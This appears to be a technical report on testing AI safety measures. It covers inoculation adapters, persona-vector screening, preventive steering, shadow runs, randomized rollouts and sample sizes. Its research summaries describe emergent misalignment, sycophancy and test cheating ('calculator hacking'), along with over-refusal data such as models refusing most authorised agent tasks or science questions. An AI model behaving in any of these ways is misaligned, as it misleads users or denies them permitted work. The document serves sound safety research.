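Some behaviours are out of reach of any prompt, because the model refuses or lacks the ability. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, keep its weights fixed, and train a second adapter on the real data.
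3. Discard the first adapter and release the model with only the second.

The first adapter serves the same purpose as the inoculation prompt, since the model already shows the trait while it learns the task. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher it did not know, wanting it to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher, while all three versions of the adapter produced models that answered in French without reliably learning the cipher.

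Two more experiments covered hate speech, which the model refused to write on request, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably. The adapters were among the best methods in all three experiments, and inoculation prompting was among the worst. This suggests that if no candidate prompt elicits the behaviour in testing, the developer can try an adapter instead of searching for better wording.

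The adapter also has drawbacks, since the developer needs data showing the unwanted trait by itself and has to run an extra round of training. Across nine experiments, the simplest version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting. The adapters achieved the best combinations of the two on average, but the uncertainty ranges were too wide to show how much better they were.

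### When the suppressed behaviour returns

Inoculation makes a behaviour depend on context and may not remove it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back emergent misalignment in a model they had inoculated. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same effect from prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt in form but had a harmless or even opposite meaning.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts would bring back misaligned behaviour after inoculation prompting. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt as the inoculation. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation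 prompt restored. Some less obvious prompts also raised the rate.

For each new prompt, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state (its activations at one layer) just before it began to answer. They calculated the cosine similarity between this state and the average state during inoculated training. For comparison, they used embeddings to measure how similar the new prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. They repeated the experiment with models inoculated against writing in capital letters. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with how often the behaviour returned.

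| Behaviour | Model size | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed for capital letters because an instruction to avoid capitals reads much like an instruction to use them. The model's hidden state can separate the two. A developer whose customers write thousands of system prompts could use the hidden-state measure to choose which prompts to test first, since it doesn't require sampling answers. But it requires the trained model, so it cannot help decide whether to start the training run. The researchers chose the test prompts by hand and studied only one model family. The correlation also does not show that the hidden state causes the behaviour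 to return.

Developers can make the unwanted behaviour harder to bring back. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion, although much of it remained. In Riché and colleagues' tests, the simplest inoculation adapter left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. Misuse is a separate concern, because inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

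### Screening the training data

A developer may be able to avoid the problem by finding the examples that would cause it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed doing this with steering directions for character traits such as sycophancy, which they call persona vectors. Let v be the persona vector, a(x, y) the model's activations when it processes prompt x with the training answer y, and y′ the answer the model would have given by itself. The score for the example, called the projection difference, is

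v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would, so training on it should push the model towards the trait. This invented example uses v = (0.6, 0.8):

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations with the training answer | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Activations with the model's own answer | (1, 1) | (3, 3.5) |
| Projection of the training answer alone | 5.0 | 5.0 |
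| Projection difference | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The two training answers are equally sycophantic, but the model would already have flattered the user in the second example, so it would learn little from that one. The developer would remove or inoculate the first example.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this kind of screening independently. They used four data sets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad examples were wrong opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or maths mistakes, depending on the data set. They scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and measured how malicious or sycophantic it had become. They compared the projection difference with influence functions, a slower method that uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each example changes a chosen behaviour. The projection difference is a simplified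 form of this estimate.

The projection methods did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were much less reliable on the maths mistakes, where projecting the training answer alone sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Wrong sums do not look malicious, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse elsewhere.

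Speed is still a strong reason to use the projection methods. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 seconds with the simpler projection, compared with 1,161 seconds with influence functions. At those rates, scoring a million examples would take about 39 hours, 16 hours and 13 days respectively.

Kowal and colleagues also screened a public collection of real conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English ones raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the researchers kept only the 5% of examples with the safest projections, the model's instruction-following score still reached 67, and its malice score was 0.8. Some of the difference in malice may come from using less data, and all the malice scores were low.

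The developer can compute the vector before the training run and may be able to keep using it for a long time. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions form early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, and that vectors from early versions still steered the finished model. For some traits, the usual procedure finds no usable vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes work instead.

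### Harmful examples and influential examples

A harmful training example can have little effect on what a model learns. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. They then used different methods to choose a fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each method.

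| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | No significant change |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least harmful, according to the classifier | About 47% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |

Removing a random fifth of the bad advice had almost no benefit, because the model learned the same thing from the remaining examples. Removing the most influential fifth prevented about a ninth of the misalignment. All the advice was bad, which put the classifier at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tried a mixture of good and bad advice. The classifier then ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as well as filtering with the classifier.

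The researchers calculated the influence scores using answers from a model they had already trained on the bad data. The scores therefore come too late to fix the first training run, and they worked less well on other models. They are most useful when a developer expects to train the same model on similar data again.

### Steering during training

A developer that wants to keep the data can add the persona vector to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. This method, called preventive steering, works on the same principle as inoculation. The vector supplies the trait, so training should change the weights less to produce it. Subtracting the vector during training can backfire. In an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), steering away from a malicious persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%,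 while using a random direction of the same size lowered it.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on sycophantic data and, separately, on data containing hallucinations (invented facts). Without steering, the trait scores rose to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait scores with the strongest preventive steering, and how much the attack success rate changed between no steering and the strongest steering.

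| Model | Sycophancy | Attack success, sycophantic data | Hallucination | Attack success, hallucination data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Preventive steering removed much of the sycophancy from Llama but far less from the larger Qwen model. With the hallucination data, it did little to reduce hallucinations but greatly increased refusals of harmful requests, which was not its purpose. Training on that data without steering seems to weaken refusals, so the steering may have been preventing that.

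The side effects on the sycophantic data were smaller, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the larger Qwen model, the attack success rate in the table ended where it started, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so the developer would not have noticed the side effects from those scores. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, which makes the small changes hard to interpret.

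The same study doesn't fairly compare preventive steering with subtracting the vector while the trained model runs. Subtraction looks much more effective, since it brought both trait scores below 6% on all three models, although Llama's answers became much less coherent when steered against hallucination. But the researchers tested subtraction on the original models, whose scores were only 4% to 34% before steering, and not on the models they had trained on the bad data. Until someone runs that test, the main argument for preventive steering is practical: the released model needs no steering, which would affect every response.

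### Which signals predict benefit

Testing a model after a small training run can show how far a behaviour will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to show a behaviour in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often it appeared in others. They converted each rate to a probit, the number of standard deviations at which a bell curve reaches that share, and found that the rates followed roughly a straight line:

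probit(rate in other subjects) = α + β × probit(rate in the trained subject)

Lines fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth model's rates in other subjects well for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). The sycophancy rate was nearly the same in other subjects as in the training subject, so a model that learns to flatter users in 60% of its answers to legal questions will probably flatter them in about 60% of its answers about finance too.

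Besides indicating risk, the same experiments show that the type of behaviour helps predict whether restricting training to late layers will work. Unsafe advice spread less to other subjects when only the last three layers were trained than when only the first three were, but for sycophancy the choice made almost no difference. A developer with sycophantic data should therefore choose another measure.

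The other signals divide in a similar way:

| Signal | What the developer needs first | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly a prompt elicits the behaviour | The model before training | Benefit of inoculating with that prompt |
| Projection difference | The model before training | Risk from an example, and often the benefit of removing it |
| Harmfulness score from a classifier | Only the data | Risk |
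| Influence score | A model already trained on the data | Benefit of removing an example |
| Hidden-state similarity | The inoculated model | Risk that a prompt brings the behaviour back |

The projection difference comes close to predicting the benefit of removing an example, because removal also takes away whatever the model would have learned from it. The prediction is less accurate when many other examples teach the same thing, as with the bad career advice. The projection difference also does not predict how well inoculation or preventive steering would work on the examples it flags. Developers can add the elicitation test for inoculation, but no comparable test for preventive steering has support yet, so the best available guide is a pilot run with several safety tests.

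## Checking that the measure helps where it is applied

Most of the signals described so far are forecasts, and some of them are wrong quite often. To check its choice, a developer has to compare cases with and without the measure, first in tests and then in live traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for automated controllers: offline tests, a period in which the new system only records what it would have done, a limited release, and a full release once the operator has tested the monitoring and the way to switch back. Later steps put more users at risk, so the developer should catch most mistakes early.

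### Running the same prompts twice

The first check is to run the same test prompts with and without the measure, keeping the model version, system prompt, tools and grading unchanged. The prompts need to include harmful ones to measure the benefit and harmless ones to measure the side effects.

Prompts written for a test may differ from what users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they developed at OpenAI that uses real ChatGPT conversations instead. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer, which no user saw. They used this to compare models, but a developer could replay the same conversations with a safety measure on and off.

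The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

Exact rates were harder to predict. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but for one kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual number was 35.2. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product. These errors should partly cancel out when a developer compares two replays that differ only in the safety measure.

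### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the selector labels live traffic and the developer records the labels without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month starting in December 2025 with the two-stage classifier they had built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The final flag rate was 0.05%, down from 0.38% in an early version. But the researchers' baseline, a last-generation system, flagged only 0.073%, so much of the fall may have come from something other than the new design. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by running the old and new selectors on the same traffic. It can also try several thresholds at once, since none of them affects users.

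A shadow run shows how many cases the selector would choose, but people have to check whether it chose well. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 10 million requests. If reviewers read 300 of the flagged requests at random and find 6 harmful ones, probably between 1% and 4% of the flags are correct. Missed requests are much harder to count. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged requests at random and find no harm, the 3/n rule implies that up to 1 in 1,000 unflagged requests could still be harmful, or about 10,000 of the 10 million.

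The people who build a selector often also decide whether to switch it on. The developers of the monitor for AI agents described in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) therefore fixed their criteria before reading the shadow data. The monitor had to have no recurring pattern of false alarms left unfixed, be cheap to run, and either catch at least one real problem or raise no alarms at all. The last criterion is lenient, because a monitor that detects nothing can pass it. The developers accepted this partly because they could return to shadow mode by changing one setting, and partly because useful defences had previously stayed in shadow mode for too long.

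### Releasing to a random part of the eligible cases

To find out whether the measure helps, the developer applies it to a random subset of the cases the selector has chosen and compares them with the other chosen cases. A shadow run can't show this, because the measure never acts.

Comparing harm before and after the release is less reliable than comparing randomly chosen groups with and without the measure. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of the variation. A developer who compares only before and after could easily credit the measure with a fall that would have happened anyway. Random groups avoid this problem because both go through the same changes.

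To test a classifier, the developer should usually randomise users instead of requests. If each request has a 50% chance of skipping the classifier, someone who tries five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one request through unscreened. The developer should also follow each user for some time after a block. Counting only the blocked request would make almost any classifier look effective, even if the user got the same answer an hour later.

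*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing changes to a system's prompts to 5–10% of traffic, watching for 24 to 48 hours and reversing them if results get worse. That period is long enough to notice a breakdown but often too short to measure a safety benefit. With a million requests a day, 5% of traffic over two days is 100,000 requests. If harm occurs once in 10,000 requests, the developer would expect only 10 harms even without the measure.

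After a longer release, the developer can apply the decision rule to the results. Suppose 500,000 requests without the measure lead to 120 harms and 500,000 with it lead to 40. Allowing for chance, the measure prevents between 1.1 and 2.1 harms per 10,000 requests. With H = 10,000 and c = 1, the benefit per request is 1.1 to 2.1 and the cost is 1, so the developer should widen the release. If the whole range were below 1, the developer should narrow or withdraw the measure. If the range included 1, the developer should continue the comparison.

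Companies don't always publish enough for outsiders to make this calculation. *SIRF* (2026) describes a system that has screened risky content on live services for several months. The paper withholds the confidence intervals and the effect on the business. It presents the live results as a sign that the system works but doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

### When withholding the measure is too dangerous

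Applying a new measure to a randomly chosen group often raises no special ethical problem, because the comparison group keeps the protections it already had. A problem arises when the possible harm is severe and the developer has good reason to think the measure works, or when the comparison would require switching off a measure already in use. For example, no developer should answer a random half of requests for help with biological weapons to test whether refusing them prevents attacks. The developer would probably learn little anyway, because attacks are so rare that there might be none in either group.

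Developers can instead pay people to attack the system with and without the measure, but they need enough attempts to detect a difference. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against their final system, compared with five in 569,000 against the version before it. At the earlier rate, they would have expected 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no real evidence of improvement. Developers can also replay old requests, which lets them study harmful answers without sending them to anyone.

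A developer can also randomise only where mistakes would be tolerable. It could lift a filter for a random sample of requests in the safety margin (those it already believes are harmless), or compare a refusal with a fallback. Where a full randomised trial isn't feasible, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance.

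Researchers sometimes don't need to randomise refusals themselves, because models choose their words partly at random. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to measure how refusals affect users of 15 models, including several versions of GPT-4. He had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and data set. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

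The method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations and exposes nobody to extra risk. It assumes that the refused and answered requests did not differ in some other way that affected whether users stayed. It also doesn't distinguish a nurse who gives up from a poisoner who gives up, so the figures don't measure net harm.

If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, the developer could check whether the measure helps by comparing what users do after requests that score just above and just below the threshold. The result would apply only to borderline requests.

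### Testing whether a signal predicts benefit

A random release can also show whether the developer selected cases by the right signal. To find out, it has to try the measure on some cases without the signal as well. It then compares the measure's effect in the two groups:

interaction = (harm prevented with the signal) − (harm prevented without the signal)

This invented example compares two signals:

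| | Signal 1 present | Signal 1 absent | Signal 2 present | Signal 2 absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without the measure | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Harm with the measure | 16% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Harm prevented, in points | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Interaction, in points | 0 | | 7 | |

Signal 1 predicts risk well, since harm is four times as common where it is present. But the measure prevents 4 harms per 100 cases whether or not the signal is present, so signal 1 doesn't help in deciding where to apply the measure. Signal 2 does not predict risk, but it is a much better guide to where the measure helps.

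The comparison should use percentage points, because the decision rule depends on the number of harms prevented per case. In relative terms, the measure prevents 20% of the harm where signal 1 is present and 80% where it is absent. That makes it look far better in the safer group, although it prevents the same number of harms per case in both.

Developers should also name the signals they want to test before they see the results. If they test 20 useless signals at the usual 5% level, they can expect one to look useful by chance.

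### How many cases a test needs

Researchers usually plan a test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. If p₁ is the harm rate without the measure and p₂ the rate with it, the number of cases needed in each arm (the group with the measure and the group without it) is about

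n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance.

| Harm without the measure | Harm with the measure | Share of harm prevented | Cases needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 75% | 73 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 75% | about 860 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 10% | about 73,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 50% | about 471,000 |

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting the fall from 10% to 2% where signal 2 is present takes about 135 cases per arm, or 270 in all. Detecting the 7-point interaction takes many more, about 450 in each of four groups, or 1,800 in all.

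When a measure is said to have no benefit in a low-risk group, often nobody has properly tested it there. If a developer finds a clear benefit in a risky group with 73 cases per arm, it might then run a test of the same size in a group where harm occurs 2% of the time. The arm without the measure would be expected to have only one or two harms, with a 23% chance of none, so even a measure that prevented every harm would probably show no statistically significant benefit.

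A larger test may also be inconclusive. Suppose a test with 1,000 cases per arm finds 20 harms without the measure and 18 with it. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 70% reduction in harm to a 50% increase. If the measure really prevents 2 harms per 1,000 cases, and H = 10,000 and c = 1, its benefit is worth 20 times its cost. The developer would then be wrong to withdraw it just because the result was not statistically significant.

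Researchers often leave out this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Using the same answers in both arms can greatly reduce the number needed. If a classifier can only block answers, the developer can generate each answer once and check which harmful ones the classifier stops. About 3,900 answers would then be enough to detect the fall from 2% to 1.8%, instead of 146,000 across two separate arms. This method works in offline tests, but it can't measure what users do after a block.

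### The same measure in different models and tasks

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that the benefit of a safety measure can vary greatly between models and tasks. The researchers studied teams of AI agents in which a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders. Each team used a single Claude model for all its agents. On five models, the researchers compared these teams with a single agent and with teams that had extra safety measures. They assigned the arrangements at random and typically ran each one about 30 times per model.

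One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Its safety score was the share of sepsis patients it selected for treatment. The other task was to build a news recommender, which got a higher safety score if it recommended less misinformation. In both tasks the safety goal conflicted with a business goal, such as keeping treatment costs down, and no program could meet both goals.

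The most reliable measure combined a written safety document with a "safety lead", a coder responsible for the whole system and authorised to change anyone's work. The table shows, in percentage points, how much safer a single agent was than an ordinary team (the gap) and how much the combined measure improved the team (the gain).

| Model | Sepsis: gap | Sepsis: gain | News: gap | News: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
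| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 84.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 29.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 11.7 |

On the sepsis task, the gain was 65 points larger for Mythos Preview than for Sonnet 4.6. Given the number of runs and the typical spread of scores, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 20 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the news task, the largest difference between models was about 12 points, close to its margin of error.

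Mythos Preview gained the most on sepsis and the least on news, so a developer couldn't have used the results on one task to decide which models needed the measure on the other. A safety lead without the document raised the average score by 26 points on sepsis but only 1.5 on news, and the gain on news could be chance.

Teams that were already fairly safe had less to gain. On the news task, ordinary teams averaged 0.75, and a full list of 50 articles could score at most 0.90 because there weren't enough accurate articles to fill it. That left about 15 points to gain, and the combined measure gained 8.5 on average. Srinivasan and colleagues mention the high starting point when explaining why the team's behaviour accounted for little of the improvement, but they didn't test whether that starting point caused the smaller gains.

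A small gap between teams and a single agent does not prove that a measure is unnecessary. Sonnet 4.6's teams did about as well on sepsis as a single agent, yet the combined measure raised their score by 19 points, because the single agent was also missing patients. By design, a higher safety score meant a lower business score. The gains therefore measure how much safer the programs became, and a developer would still have to decide whether that was worth the extra cost. Another limitation is that all five models are from Anthropic.

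### Over-refusal tests

Developers measure side effects by making the same comparison on harmless cases. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first dedicated test for refusals of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, in ten categories, that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) notes that it also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

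A good score on XSTest is no longer a good predictor of results on newer over-refusal tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between XSTest results and its own over-refusal scores. It also found that models that refused harmful prompts more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too (rank correlation 0.84).

Running a test before and after a change shows how much of the over-refusal the change causes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tested two open models this way with difficult prompts from the OR-Bench test. Alignment training, the stage meant to make the models behave as intended, raised refusals from 3.6% to 81.5% in the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% in the larger one. The models should refuse some of the prompts, so the rise is more informative than the final figure.

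*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that use tools on matched versions of each task, including an authorised version that looks risky and an unauthorised one that looks routine. The table shows some of the 17 results.

| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
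| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorised tasks, so safety alone doesn't explain GPT-5.5's low completion rate. Comparing the two Qwen versions comes closest to testing a model with and without a safety measure. The ordinary version is 31 points safer, but its completion rate on authorised tasks is 53 points lower. An agent may also fail a task because it lacks the skill, so the matched versions of each task are kept similar in difficulty.

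Yang and colleagues then added a small module that revises an agent's reasoning before it acts. Across ten systems, completion of authorised tasks rose by an average of 18.2 points and safety by 5.4. Completion improved in all ten, but safety fell in two. Operators of those two systems would have made them less safe by relying on the average.

Ranking models by refusal rate alone can be misleading. Weidener and colleagues sent 19 models biology prompts that differed mainly in the protein involved, from harmless human proteins to toxins, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at refusing the riskier prompts while answering the harmless ones, but it ranked seventh for refusals overall. It is also debatable whether models should refuse all the riskier prompts, since a protein that binds to a toxin might be used to treat poisoning by it.

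*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar contrast between two Claude models. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% and 7%. A developer who compared only the refusal rates for toxin sequences would miss most of the difference between the models.

### What the Fable 5 scores measure

Ordinary ability tests also reveal side effects if the measure stays on. When outside companies tested Fable 5 in June, its classifiers refused many of their questions. Vals AI had Opus 4.8 answer whenever Fable 5 refused (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this combination scored 93.18%. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from 2nd place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

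The difference of 37.6 points between the two calculations consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and it answered at least 89% of the rest correctly.

| What is running | What the score measures | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| The model without classifiers | The model's ability | No independent score |
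| Model, classifiers and fallback | What users of Anthropic's apps get | 93.18% |
| Model and classifiers, refusals count as failures | What API customers without a fallback get | 55.56% |

Both published scores are for a whole deployment, so a tester would have to compare them with the first row to find the classifiers' effect. Independent testers couldn't do this because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5, the version without the relevant safeguards, to the public. The scores also predate the August retuning of the biology filter.

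An average over many subjects can hide the effect almost completely. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index from 75.14% to only 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the next version. The overall score fell by about one point, but the score on one test, SRE Bench, fell from 22.90% to 10.69%. Fallback models had helped with 195 of that test's 262 tasks. Developers should therefore report side effects by subject.

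### User reports and signs of bad selection

User reports can reveal problems that a score misses. The biology software company LatchBio reported that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. A benchmark records such a refusal as one failed task, but the user also loses the work done so far. As with age prediction, though, complaints reveal little about the cases a selector misses, and Kireyev's results suggest that some users just leave.

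One sign that a developer may be selecting the wrong cases is a concentration of flags in a single product, language or field. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general test but 26% of those in GPQA, a harder test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble understanding technical text. Flags can also be concentrated because the harm is, so reviewers should read a random sample of those flags before the developer changes the threshold.

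Flags that depend on irrelevant details are harder to justify. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a choice between a sure option and a gamble in a task about the model's own autonomy. The model's safeguards refused 89% of the requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A developer can check for this problem by changing the order or wording of flagged requests without changing their meaning.

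Frequent successful appeals are another warning, although they show only the minimum number of mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 flagged users appeal and 45 succeed, at least 4.5% of the flags were wrong.

The most serious sign of failure is that harm among the treated cases is no lower than in a random comparison group, if the test was large enough to detect a difference. A fall in harm over time is weak evidence that the measure works, particularly if the developer selected accounts or deployments after an unusually bad week, since most would have improved anyway. If harm is lower among the treated cases than in the comparison group but stays high overall, the measure works, but the selector is probably missing the cases that matter. The developer should then look for harm among the untreated cases and try the measure on a random sample of them.
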